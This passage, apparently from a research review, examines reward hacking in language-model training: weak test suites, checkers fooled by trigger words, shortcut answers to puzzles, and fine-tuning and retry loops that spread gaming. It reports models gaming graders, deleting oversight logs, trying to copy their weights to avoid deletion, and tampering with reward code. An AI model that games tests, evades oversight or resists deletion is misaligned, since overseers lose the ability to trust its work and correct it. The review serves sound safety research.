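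The experiment therefore compares two imperfect checkers. Zhang counted about 15 per cent of the rewarded attempts as false positives, but only about 7 per cent of rewarded attempts were truly wrong. Some correct programs also went unrewarded because they failed the supposedly better tests. Both would shrink the difference between the two sets of models.

### Selection of existing mistakes

False positives made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference well within the noise. Zhang also preregistered a longer experiment, with new runs of 800 steps for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, and again found no growth in the share of false positives. The DeepSeek runs would probably have revealed a rise of half a percentage point per hundred steps, or four points over the whole run. The Llama runs were less sensitive and would have missed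 a rise of that size more often than not. Both sets of runs reused the same 250 tasks.

Growth was possible in principle, because every pass was a false positive in about 12 per cent of the groups with at least one pass. In those groups, GRPO gave all its positive weight to attempts that failed the extra tests.

To see where the mistakes came from, Zhang took the 11 tasks with the most persistent false positives and sampled the untrained models on them again. On nine of these tasks (seven or ten under other ways of averaging), the untrained models' false positives showed the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. On the task with the largest leak, all 55 programs that Zhang judged truly wrong were different from one another. A search for hard-coded answers and similar tricks found none.

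Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. This part of the evidence is exploratory, but it fits the odds rule, under which buggy code does not become more common relative to correct code if both always pass.

The experiment covered models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and a few hundred steps, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that. A stronger model might learn to guess which cases the tests leave out, a skill that would carry over from task to task. Zhang used GRPO throughout and did not fine-tune a model on the accepted programs or retry a task until something passed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how retrying changes the mix of training data.

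### Keywords that always earn a reward

Persistent errors did far more damage in a study by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into the checker. One faulty checker accepted any answer within 10 per cent of the right value. Others accepted any response that contained a particular word, whatever the answer. Training ran for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. These are the shares of single attempts that the trained models got right on new sums:

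| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10 per cent of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those in a response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those in a response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the word was "Certainly", the models opened every response with it and mostly went on to do the sum properly. They stopped improving because almost every attempt soon passed, which left little to learn from. When the word was "python", they wrote code, did not run it, and made up its output. The reward strengthened this whole way of answering, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

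Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, take the set $S_t$ of responses that contain it and average the advantages $A^*$ that an accurate checker would have given them:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

This value is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers measured it for many three-word phrases before training, then trained a model with each phrase as the trigger. The phrase "to the result" had a value of 0.27, and the model levelled off at 68 per cent. "Reason step by" had a value of −0.13 and appeared in about 13 per cent of responses at the start. That model ended up repeating its instructions endlessly and scored 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had a similar value, −0.14, but was less than half as common, and it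 died out. That model reached 89 per cent, about the same as with an accurate checker.

How often a model writes "python" before training matters here, much as starting frequency does in Geodesic's toy models. When Egashira and colleagues began with a version of Qwen that never wrote "python", the faulty checker had no effect. The checker's error also seems to need to be fairly consistent before a model builds a habit around it. When the checker rewarded "python" 80 per cent of the time, the base models learned slowly but did not collapse completely, and at 50 per cent they learned almost normally.

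The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how well the models did. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right value, which halved the range of errors it let through. The models did worse than when it accepted errors on both sides, presumably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

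Egashira and colleagues planted their faults, so they knew that an easy exploit existed. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault that a designer could easily overlook. Its puzzles describe a set of trains and state which ones go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests the rule on the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass without finding a general rule by listing the eastbound trains by name.

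To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

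The experiment seems to have used one run per checker, but the gap is large and a single change to the checker removed it. Helff and colleagues also tested finished models, and those results were less consistent. Several models trained with RLVR used the shortcut, while none of the models without it did. GPT-5-nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. But the larger GPT-5 used it only four times in 1,000 puzzles, and Olmo 3 32B, also trained with RLVR, never used it. Its successor, Olmo 3.1, had more reinforcement learning and used the shortcut 13 times. The models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is much better evidence that the checker was the cause.

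### Fine-tuning on right and wrong programs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is closer to the retry loop than GRPO is. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on competition programming. The researchers sampled five attempts at each problem from Qwen3-4B and marked them with HardTests, a demanding set of generated tests. They kept 4,989 problems that had at least one pass and one failure, and built three training sets from them, each with one attempt per problem. One set contained only passes, one contained only failures, and one contained attempts chosen at random. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

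| Fine-tuning data | Solved in a single attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Passing attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Failing attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |

Training on passing attempts gave the best results of the three sets, so the quality of the filter seems to matter. But all three sets made single attempts worse, and the random set did more harm than the all-failing set. The evaluation had only 105 problems, so the gain from 56.2 to 60 per cent amounts to four problems. The experiment also compared right programs with wrong ones that had failed the tests, so it does not show what happens when a developer trains on wrong programs that pass a weak test suite.

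He and colleagues came closer to answering that question with GRPO. They trained the same model on about 5,000 problems, using either HardTests or the weaker tests from an earlier collection called TACO. After training with the TACO tests, the model solved 37.0 per cent of problems in a single attempt, slightly fewer than before training. After training with HardTests, it solved 39.4 per cent. The difference was larger when the model had ten attempts, with 57.1 per cent solved after training with TACO and 64.8 per cent after HardTests.

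TACO's tests let incorrect programs through much more often than MBPP's do. When another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote the programs, only 61 per cent of those that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 79 per cent for HardTests. On the hardest problems, the figures were 18 and 56 per cent. But TACO's tests also rejected 21 per cent of the correct programs, compared with 8 per cent for HardTests, so some of the harm may have come from rejecting correct programs.

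### Why the results differ

Model size and training time cannot be the whole explanation. The Qwen model that collapsed in the arithmetic study had 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly more than Zhang's, and the shortcut in the train puzzles appeared within 400 steps, the length of Zhang's training run.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue that the outcome depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They place the MBPP errors among those a model cannot exploit. That label fits the outcome, but it is hard to apply in advance. Zhang's models could produce the wrong programs, since they were already writing them before training began.

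A more specific difference is that one habit earned a reward on every task in the arithmetic and train experiments, like the shared wrong answer that spread in the multiplication network of Li and colleagues. Writing "python" works for any sum, and listing the trains works for any set of trains. In MBPP, a bug that passes one task's tests usually earns nothing on the next. One could test this explanation by removing every MBPP test that uses an empty list, so that code that ignores empty lists would pass on many tasks, and seeing whether that bug spreads.

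Real test suites may already have shared gaps of this kind. In an evaluation by He and colleagues, 30 per cent of the wrong programs failed because they were too slow. Tests with small inputs would reward slow brute-force solutions on many problems, which might be why the TACO tests did harm and the MBPP tests did not. Nobody has checked whether brute-force programs became more common during that training.

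How often honest attempts earn a reward probably matters too. Roughly 60 per cent of attempts in Zhang's training passed the original tests, so there was less to gain from a trick. In the arithmetic study, only about 20 per cent of the models' attempts were correct at the start. In the train puzzles, 458 of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted in finished models were in the harder half of the difficulty levels.

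Newer experiments on larger programming tasks have had mixed results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes training with added tests that caught a quarter of the false positives. The added tests lowered the training reward, but the model did not do detectably better on held-out tasks, which agrees with Zhang. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar comparison, with 4,889 tasks on each side, and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the original tests reward behaviour that transfers less well to new tasks. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also reports better generalization on competition problems after training with about 200 varied tests per problem. Stronger tests can change which correct programs earn a reward as well as which wrong ones do, so a higher score after training does not by itself show that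 false positives were the problem.

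## From flawed training tasks to new ones: expert iteration and fine-tuning on hacks

The models in Countdown-Code also cheated on other programming problems with similar prompts, but this doesn't show whether they would cheat on different kinds of tasks. If gaming spreads to those too, training on a few badly checked tasks could change how a model behaves on tasks whose checkers have no flaws.

### Four flawed data sets and four new ones

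An early direct test, from 2024, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which the rewarded answer was not the honest or helpful one. They trained the model on four sets and tested it on the other four.

| Role | Situation | Answer that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A user states an opinion and asks for the model's view | The user's opinion |
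| Training | A user states a false belief and asks about it | The false belief |
| Training | A person asks about an event they did not see | What the person wrongly thinks happened |
| Training | A grader announces the points for each answer | The answer with the most points, even if it is wrong |
| Test | The model can win a person's approval | An unethical action |
| Test | The model can win a reward for itself | An unethical action |
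| Test | The model chooses between two programs | The program that passes a faulty test |
| Test | The model sorts someone's email | Hiding a message that accuses the model of doing harm |

The choice between two programs comes closest to test-gaming. One question calls for a function that returns the area of a rectangle, but one of its three tests wrongly gives the area of a 10 by 20 rectangle as 0. The model can choose a correct function, which fails that test, or a chain of if-statements that returns the three expected answers, similar to the lookup table for the median task.

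The researchers first taught the model to reason in a scratchpad, a passage at the start of each response that did not count towards the reward. They told the model in the prompt that no person or grader would see the scratchpad. Then, in each of 15 rounds of expert iteration, the model answered 100 questions from each training set five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each question.

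This procedure selects very strongly for hacks. The honest answer to these questions never gets the top score, so the procedure keeps a hack whenever at least one of the five responses contains one. If a model hacks 30 per cent of the time, the procedure keeps a hack for $1-0.7^5$, or 83 per cent, of the questions. If the model then imitated this data perfectly, almost all of the next round's data would be hacks. The experiment therefore can't show whether rare gaming grows gradually, as in the worked model. It produces a model that games its training tasks, and then measures what that model does on other tasks.

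On average, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on the four test sets after training as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in the email task to 19 points in the choice between programs.

The 19-point rise is the most relevant result for test-gaming, but training may only have taught the model to take a stated scoring rule literally, which is a milder habit than looking for flaws in a test. In each question, the model was told that only the tests would count. In one response, the trained model noted this in its scratchpad and then picked the hard-coded program. A conscientious programmer might do the same given such explicit instructions.

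The multiple-choice format also makes hacking unusually easy, because the model only has to name the letter of a hack that someone has already written. The researchers had built some harder tasks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could not carry out the hacks in them even when told to.

### Reasoning about the grader

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label samples of the model's scratchpad reasoning from before and after training. After training, the model more often worked out what the user or grader believed and answered accordingly, and it more often considered how someone would evaluate its response.

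The researchers suggest that training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to high reward. When a model trains on several flawed data sets, the most strongly reinforced reasoning would be the kind that works on all of them, such as asking what the grader will reward. That reasoning would then work on new tasks too. This is the same idea as the reward-seeking habit in *Physics of RL*, but applied to a real language model instead of a toy one.

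The labels are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, since the written reasoning could have changed alongside the behaviour without causing it. In a second set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples from GPT-4, which they had instructed to want human approval above all else. The resulting models hacked held-out data sets about 35 per cent of the time when the examples included scratchpad reasoning, and about 25 per cent when they contained only answers. So written reasoning about the grader may help hacking spread to new tasks, but it isn't necessary.

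Across four versions of this experiment, hacking on held-out data sets rose to between 1.3 and 2 times the level of the best comparison model. Two versions used fine-tuning, and the other two put 20 examples in the prompt, which was less effective. With scratchpad reasoning, the prompt examples increased hacking on data sets similar to the ones they came from, but had little effect on the four more serious test sets.

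Fine-tuning the comparison models on honest examples also increased hacking in most versions. The researchers suggest that almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the honest examples may have taught the model to handle the question format. Comparing the model trained on hacks only with the original would therefore have overstated the effect of the hacks.

Models now reason about the grader even without an experiment designed to elicit it. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that often reason about how their work will be evaluated and then deliberately get a high score in an unintended way, sometimes over several steps.

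### Harmless hacks from another model

Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested whether harmless hacks would also generalize. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), they had GPT-4o write 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks, such as writing an email, a poem or a simple function. In each dialogue, the user explains how they will judge the result, for example by looking for polite phrases or running a few unit tests. The assistant then gives a poor answer that scores well on that measure. The researchers removed any dialogue that GPT-4o judged harmful or dishonest.

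They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen3 models on the dialogues. All four hacked more in new settings. Some of the new tasks closely resembled the training data, but others let the model choose its own grader or write its own reward function. The trained models tended to choose graders who would overlook poor work and to write functions that always gave the maximum score.

The most demanding test was a game of chess that the model played by typing commands into a computer. To cheat, it had to read the code that ran the game, find a weakness and carry out a plan in several steps. The trained model tried to cheat in 94 per cent of games, even when nobody had suggested it, but its success rate when explicitly told to hack fell from 27 per cent before training to 8 per cent after. A control model fine-tuned on ordinary dialogues also got worse, so the researchers attribute the drop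 to the training format, in which every dialogue has a single turn.

What the models learned is less certain. In nearly every dialogue, an assistant seeking a high score would do whatever the user's criteria mentioned, so a model could have learned to do what the criteria mention without learning to seek a high score. A commenter on *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, a post about the experiment, proposed distinguishing these possibilities by adding tasks whose criteria penalize a named behaviour. One of the researchers agreed that the data left the question open. On some questions, the fine-tuned models had information that the grader would punish a behaviour, but were worse than the original model at avoiding it. A model seeking a high score would have avoided it. A habit of doing what the criteria mention probably accounts for part of the result, though it doesn't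 explain why the models preferred careless graders.

GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways that had nothing to do with scores. It described plans for a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Such misbehaviour was generally rarer than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, though in some tests attempts to avoid deletion were not. It persisted when Taylor and colleagues heavily diluted the hacks with ordinary dialogues, but did not appear when they trained GPT-4.1 on the coding tasks alone. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no emergent misalignment in models that discovered their hacks through reinforcement learning.

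### From minor harm to serious harm

The users in those dialogues practically invited the assistant to aim for the stated measure. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which every task makes clear that the hack is forbidden or unethical. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 write 8,993 tasks that varied in how much harm the hack would do and in whether some form of oversight might catch it. Each prompt explains how the reward works and lists the available commands. The model replies once with the commands to run, and a program written for that task checks whether it hacked successfully.

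In one task, the model controls a drone that surveys a warehouse after a fire, and it earns a point for every hot spot in the drone's images. No hot spots are left, but the drone carries a welding torch, and the model could earn several points by setting pallets on fire. Using the torch leaves an entry in the flight log that deducts 100 points, but the model also has a command that deletes log entries. The highest-scoring plan is therefore to light the pallets and delete the entry.

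For training, the researchers chose about 750 tasks in which a hack would do only minor harm, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one high-scoring response to each. The responses included hacks wherever a task allowed them and contained no reasoning. When half of the training tasks had oversight, successful hacking on serious-harm tasks with oversight rose from 28 to 78 per cent. When none of the training tasks had oversight, it rose from 23 to 50 per cent. (The two starting figures are for the same untrained model, and the difference is small enough to be chance.)

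The second result is more surprising, because the model evaded oversight much more often after training that included no examples of doing so. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, showed a smaller increase when oversight was part of the training and very little when it was not. With only two models, this is weak evidence that larger models generalize further.

The score counts only hacks that worked and went undetected. If a model tried to hack before training but chose the wrong commands, its score would rise once it chose the right ones. Some of the rise could therefore come from greater skill with this kind of task.

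The researchers checked the tasks more carefully than is usual for model-generated data. Two contractors reviewed 50 of them for possible hacks and for mistakes in the programs that judged the responses.

| | Tasks meant to allow a hack | Tasks meant not to |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 25 | 25 |
| Allowed or ruled out a hack as intended | 25 | 17 |
| Also had no major error in the judging programs | 22 | 16 |

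The main results depend on tasks that allow a hack, and errors in 12 per cent of those could not explain a rise of 50 points. The other tasks are less reliable, which makes it harder to distinguish a model that hacks only when hacking is rewarded from one that behaves badly everywhere. The contractors also rated harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Tasks meant to rate 1 averaged 2.2, and tasks meant to rate 5 averaged 4.1, so the gap in harm between training and testing was about half as wide as planned.

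*Appendices supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking*, a supplement, reports a control experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini only on tasks that allowed no hack. The model hacked less than before, so familiarity with the format does not seem to produce hacking by itself, at least in the smaller model.

It is also unclear how far the result generalizes beyond these tasks. One model wrote all of them to the same plan, so the training and test tasks differ in harm but look alike. Every prompt states that the model is undergoing reinforcement learning and describes the reward in detail. In a small sample of GPT-4.1's written reasoning, 8 of 25 responses treated the situation as a simulation or a test. A model might hack such a task because it treats the prompt as a story in which it is expected to hack.

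### Which new tasks the gaming reaches

None of these experiments found that gaming spreads evenly. The 2024 researchers saw this most clearly when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo only to agree with users' opinions. The habit spread to other ways of pleasing people, and the model scored higher on every data set except the email task and the choice between programs, where it could pick code that games its tests. The researchers considered these two the least similar to the training questions.

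*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the opposite. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent, and training it to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. But this experiment deliberately trained a hacker for another model to catch, and that hacker may have learned to exploit rewards more generally than a model trained only on 500 flattering answers.

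Similarity of task may matter more than similarity of topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing), then tested them on all the others. Harmful answers spread easily between topics within the same task, but less easily between tasks. Advice and tutoring were an exception. Training on either one strongly affected the other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The study used harmful answers rather than hacks, but the pattern resembles the one in the 2024 experiment.

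Askin and colleagues also found that harmful answers were more common when the prompt left more room for a plausible harmful answer. Something similar probably applies to gaming tests. A model disposed to hack can do so only where it sees a hack it can carry out, so a low rate of hacking on a new task may reflect a lack of opportunity.

A model's ability also limits how far hacking spreads to new tasks. In EleutherAI's tests on unfamiliar exploits, fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look, rather than teaching them new ones, though there were a few exceptions.

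### Hacks by another model and hacks the model finds itself

In both of the later studies, a different model from the one being trained wrote the hacks, whereas in a self-training cycle the model writes its own. This difference affects what fine-tuning teaches, as a short calculation shows.

Fine-tuning on an output $y$ pushes the parameters in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which makes $y$ more likely. If the outputs are the model's own and nobody filters them, the average push is

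$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. On average, then, the model has nothing to learn from its own unfiltered output. If the developer keeps only passing outputs, the average push becomes

$$\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[V\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\frac{1}{p}\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}\big(V,\nabla\log\pi\big),$$

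where $V$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $p$ is the pass rate. Only differences between passing and failing outputs have any effect. (This describes the start of training with plenty of samples. A small sample adds random drift.)

When another model writes the examples, the student learns everything that distinguishes the writer from itself, including the writer's vocabulary, level of effort and attitude to the user, whether or not these relate to the hack. It can also learn hacks that it would almost never have found by itself.

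Researchers already have to allow for this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares models trained on their own answers with models trained on another model's. Training a model on its own unfiltered answers would have produced almost no change, so to give the models something to learn, the researchers applied an arbitrary filter that rejected every response containing a word beginning with "a".

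In the 2024 flattery experiment, researchers took GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers to opinion questions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 that agreed with the user and another on 500 unfiltered ones. Since the same model wrote both sets, the difference between the copies must come from the selection. This is the cleanest evidence in these studies that filtering a model's own output can spread a bad habit to new tasks, although the habit did not spread to choosing between programs. Training did affect that choice in the 15-round experiment, which used four flawed data sets and a scratchpad, but its design does not show which of these differences was responsible.

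Work on ordinary skills also suggests that examples from another model cause more side effects. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how much accuracy they lost on others, including two safety tests. They compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers, which came either from a larger Llama model or from the model itself, sampled once before training. On the instruction-following task, fine-tuning on the larger model's answers caused the largest losses on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers still caused larger losses than GRPO for a similar gain. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which is close to expert iteration, greatly reduced the losses.

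If hacking spreads the way these side effects do, fine-tuning on another model's hacks exaggerates how far self-training would spread it. But Chen and colleagues measured lost skills, and gaming the grader may spread differently. In self-training on flawed tasks, the filter can also select gamed samples, so the cancellation in the equations would not remove the gaming.

Training a model on its own text does not guarantee safety either. Askin and colleagues had student models write their own answers while a misaligned teacher model supplied only a probability for each token. These students became more misaligned than others that had imitated the teacher's answers. A pass-or-fail checker gives far less information than such a teacher, but in both cases a model can learn something from the feedback that nobody would find by reading the prompts.

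Hacking has spread much less where models have had to find harder hacks for themselves. In an experiment discussed in Wang and colleagues' survey, Denison and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude 2 on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to game its reward. Success at the easy stages made later tampering more likely, but the trained model still overwrote its own reward function in only 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.1 per cent, compared with none of 100,000 for the original model. In the low-harm study, by contrast, GPT-4.1 hacked at least half of the serious tasks. Demonstrations of hacking and a wider range of training tasks might both have contributed to that difference.

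### What this implies for repeated rounds

Only the 2024 experiment repeated the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning. It shows that hacks a model finds for itself can affect its behaviour on new tasks, but the conditions were extreme. Every training question rewarded a hack, whereas cheats were rare in the fine-tuning data that Khalifa and colleagues used. Honest answers also could not get the top score, so the experiment leaves out the competition between honest work and gaming, which determines which one grows under the odds rule.

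The two fine-tuning studies involve no selection. They put the hacks into the training data, so they can't show whether a model would have found them or whether a checker would have passed them. They do measure how much a model games tasks it has not yet trained on, which is an input that the odds rule requires but doesn't provide. In the low-harm study, the rise from 28 to 78 per cent multiplied the odds of a successful hack by about nine. One round of selection would have the same effect on the training tasks if hacks passed nine times as often as honest attempts, but the study found this increase on tasks where no selection had taken place.

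A developer who then added those tasks to the next round would start with much more gaming than before, and any flaw in the tasks' checkers would increase it further. The low-harm study raises this as a speculative possibility, in which small hacks lead to larger ones and training reinforces each in turn. A good checker on the new tasks would stop this escalation, because hacks would no longer pass. How the developer collects the samples would also affect how fast gaming grows, and none of these experiments let the model retry after reading an error message.

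The low-harm tasks would be good for testing this because they come with programs that score each response and they range from trivial harm to murder. The researchers name expert iteration as the simplest next step, which means sampling the model's own responses, keeping those with high reward, and training on them. They don't plan to run that experiment themselves.

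## Retrying with feedback, then training on the attempt that passed

A model told that its last attempt scored badly can work out why and try something it would rarely have tried on its first attempt. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, put this kind of retry loop inside expert iteration and compared it with ordinary sampling. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether such a loop increases gaming, though it used very few runs.

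### What retrying did by itself

The experiment used five tasks on which a model could earn a high reward only by gaming. From least to most serious, the gaming was agreeing with a user's opinion, overpraising a user's work, falsely reporting that a job was finished (two tasks), and changing the code that computes the model's own reward. The tasks are slightly modified from the Claude 2 study by Denison and colleagues.

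In the loop, the model makes an attempt and sees its reward. If the reward is below a threshold, the model is prompted to reflect on how to improve, then tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in context. The loop stops at the first attempt that reaches the threshold.

McKee-Reid and colleagues first ran this loop without training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, never gamed the second version of the false-report task in 10,240 single attempts, but it did so in about 2 per cent of loops. Three stronger models of the time gamed it in up to 97 per cent of loops. Two of those three, GPT-4o and o1-mini, had gamed it in 0.2 and 1.1 per cent of single attempts.

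Extra attempts alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. It produced no cases in 10,240 attempts, so its true rate is unlikely to be above 0.03 per cent. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed in only 0.3 per cent of loops, so the feedback must have changed what the model tried. But without training, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini tampered with its reward code in the loop.

A model may respond this way without much cunning. According to the prompt, the highest scores go to helpful responses that answer correctly, so a low score for an honest report suggests that the report was wrong. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that the model's reasoning was often not coherently deceptive, and that it sometimes tried to finish the job even though it had been told it was too late. In other cases the intention to deceive was plain. One partly trained model reported honestly at first,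 then wrote a plan to deceive the user and carried it out.

Newer models also exploit retries. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 models on long analyses of biological data, allowing up to three attempts at each step and telling the model when an answer had failed. On multiple-choice questions, the models tended to guess their way through the options. Shaked and Nagisetty regard this as a sign of reward hacking and excluded these questions (177 of 662) from their analysis of retries, but they don't report how often it happened. A model guessing among four options would succeed within three attempts 75 per cent of the time if it never repeated a rejected answer, compared with 58 per cent if its guesses were independent.

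### How feedback changes the accepted samples

On any one task, independent retries leave the ratio of gamed to honest passes unchanged, but feedback can change it. Let $h$ be everything the model has seen since the loop began, including failed attempts, rewards and reflections. A first attempt comes from $\pi(y\mid x)$ and a later one from $\pi(y\mid x,h)$. Suppose the feedback multiplies the probability of a gamed pass by $\lambda_G$ and that of an honest pass by $\lambda_H$. Among the passes that follow feedback, the odds rule becomes

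$$\frac{\text{gamed passes}}{\text{honest passes}}=\frac{\lambda_G}{\lambda_H}\cdot\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

A model might pass a hard task honestly on 1 per cent of first attempts and by gaming the test on 0.001 per cent. With independent retries, the accepted samples would contain one gamed solution per thousand honest ones, however many attempts the loop allowed. If feedback tripled the honest rate to 3 per cent on later attempts but raised the gaming rate two-thousandfold to 2 per cent, about 38 per cent of the samples accepted from a loop of up to five attempts would be gamed.

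These numbers are invented, and feedback could equally favour honest work. When the task is to compute a median, a message that the function fails on lists of even length would help the model write a correct program, but a low score alone would not. If no honest attempt can pass a task, the honest pass rate is zero, and multiplying it by $\lambda_H$ leaves it at zero.

Measurements of how much feedback helps honest work vary. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, had models write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Before this training, QwQ-32B solved 54 per cent of the tasks at least once in 128 separate attempts, and 57 per cent in 16 chains of eight attempts, where it read the test results between attempts. After training on such chains, it solved 76 per cent with separate attempts and 82 per cent with chains. *VRL-Bench* (2026) describes an agent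 whose share of correct answers rose from 36 to 50 per cent over repeated trials without seeing any reflections. Some of its fresh attempts succeeded where attempts guided by reflection had failed.

Training on the successful attempt without $h$ therefore gets around the requirement that a model must sample a behaviour before training can strengthen it. Training can strengthen the strategy even if the model would never have found it in thousands of single attempts.

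Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, analyse this step mathematically. For a model that makes one attempt, reads a written critique and tries again, fine-tuning on the successful second attempts follows the gradient

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward. The samples come from the model with feedback, but the update applies to the model without it. Multiplying each sample by $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x,h)$ would correct for the difference and recover the ordinary objective for single attempts. In the example above, a gamed sample would then count for only 1/2,000 as much.

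Song and colleagues left this correction out of their method because the weights vary so much for long outputs that using them made training less stable and the results worse. They also wanted the shift in distribution, because attempts made after a critique are usually better. The same shift is harmful if the feedback helps the model find a flaw in the checker.

Their baseline could add to the problem. They compare the reward of each second attempt with the average reward of the first attempts. If every first attempt fails and every second attempt passes, all the second attempts get a strong positive weight, whereas with GRPO applied to the second attempts alone, the model would learn nothing from that group. A hack that always worked after feedback would therefore keep being reinforced until first attempts used it too.

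Whether the developer removes the feedback from the training text also matters. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole conversation, including the feedback, improved second attempts but barely changed first ones. *Learning to Correct* (2026) describes a method that trains for success over a series of dependent retries, which is a different goal from improving first attempts. A model that learned to game tests through such training might do so only after a failed attempt, in which case a test of single attempts would miss it.

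### Training on the successful retries

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the first four tasks in order, with one round of expert iteration per task. They reserved the fifth task, in which the model could tamper with the reward code, for testing.

One version of the training used single attempts, while the other let the model retry with feedback, up to five attempts in all, and added only the successful attempt to the training set. Each version had a budget of 2.2 million output tokens across the four tasks, and the researchers ran each one three times. They ended a run early if a task yielded fewer than ten samples. In the tests, every model made 1,024 single attempts per task with no feedback, so the results measure how each model tends to behave without it.

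The table gives the number of training samples in runs 1, 2 and 3. A dash means that the run had already ended.

| Training task | Single attempts | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with an opinion | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overpraising work | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| False report, first version | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| False report, second version | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

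Retrying helped most on tasks that the models rarely gamed. It was wasteful on the first task, which GPT-4o-mini already gamed in 61 per cent of single attempts. After two tasks, the models trained on single attempts gamed the third only once or twice in a thousand attempts. At that rate, collecting ten samples that gamed it would take 5,000 to 10,000 attempts, and two of the three runs ended at that task.

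In two of the three runs with retries, the trained model sometimes tampered with its reward code. In one case it wrote that it would change the reward function to trick the oversight into giving it a higher score, then did so on a single attempt. The models trained on single attempts never tampered with theirs.

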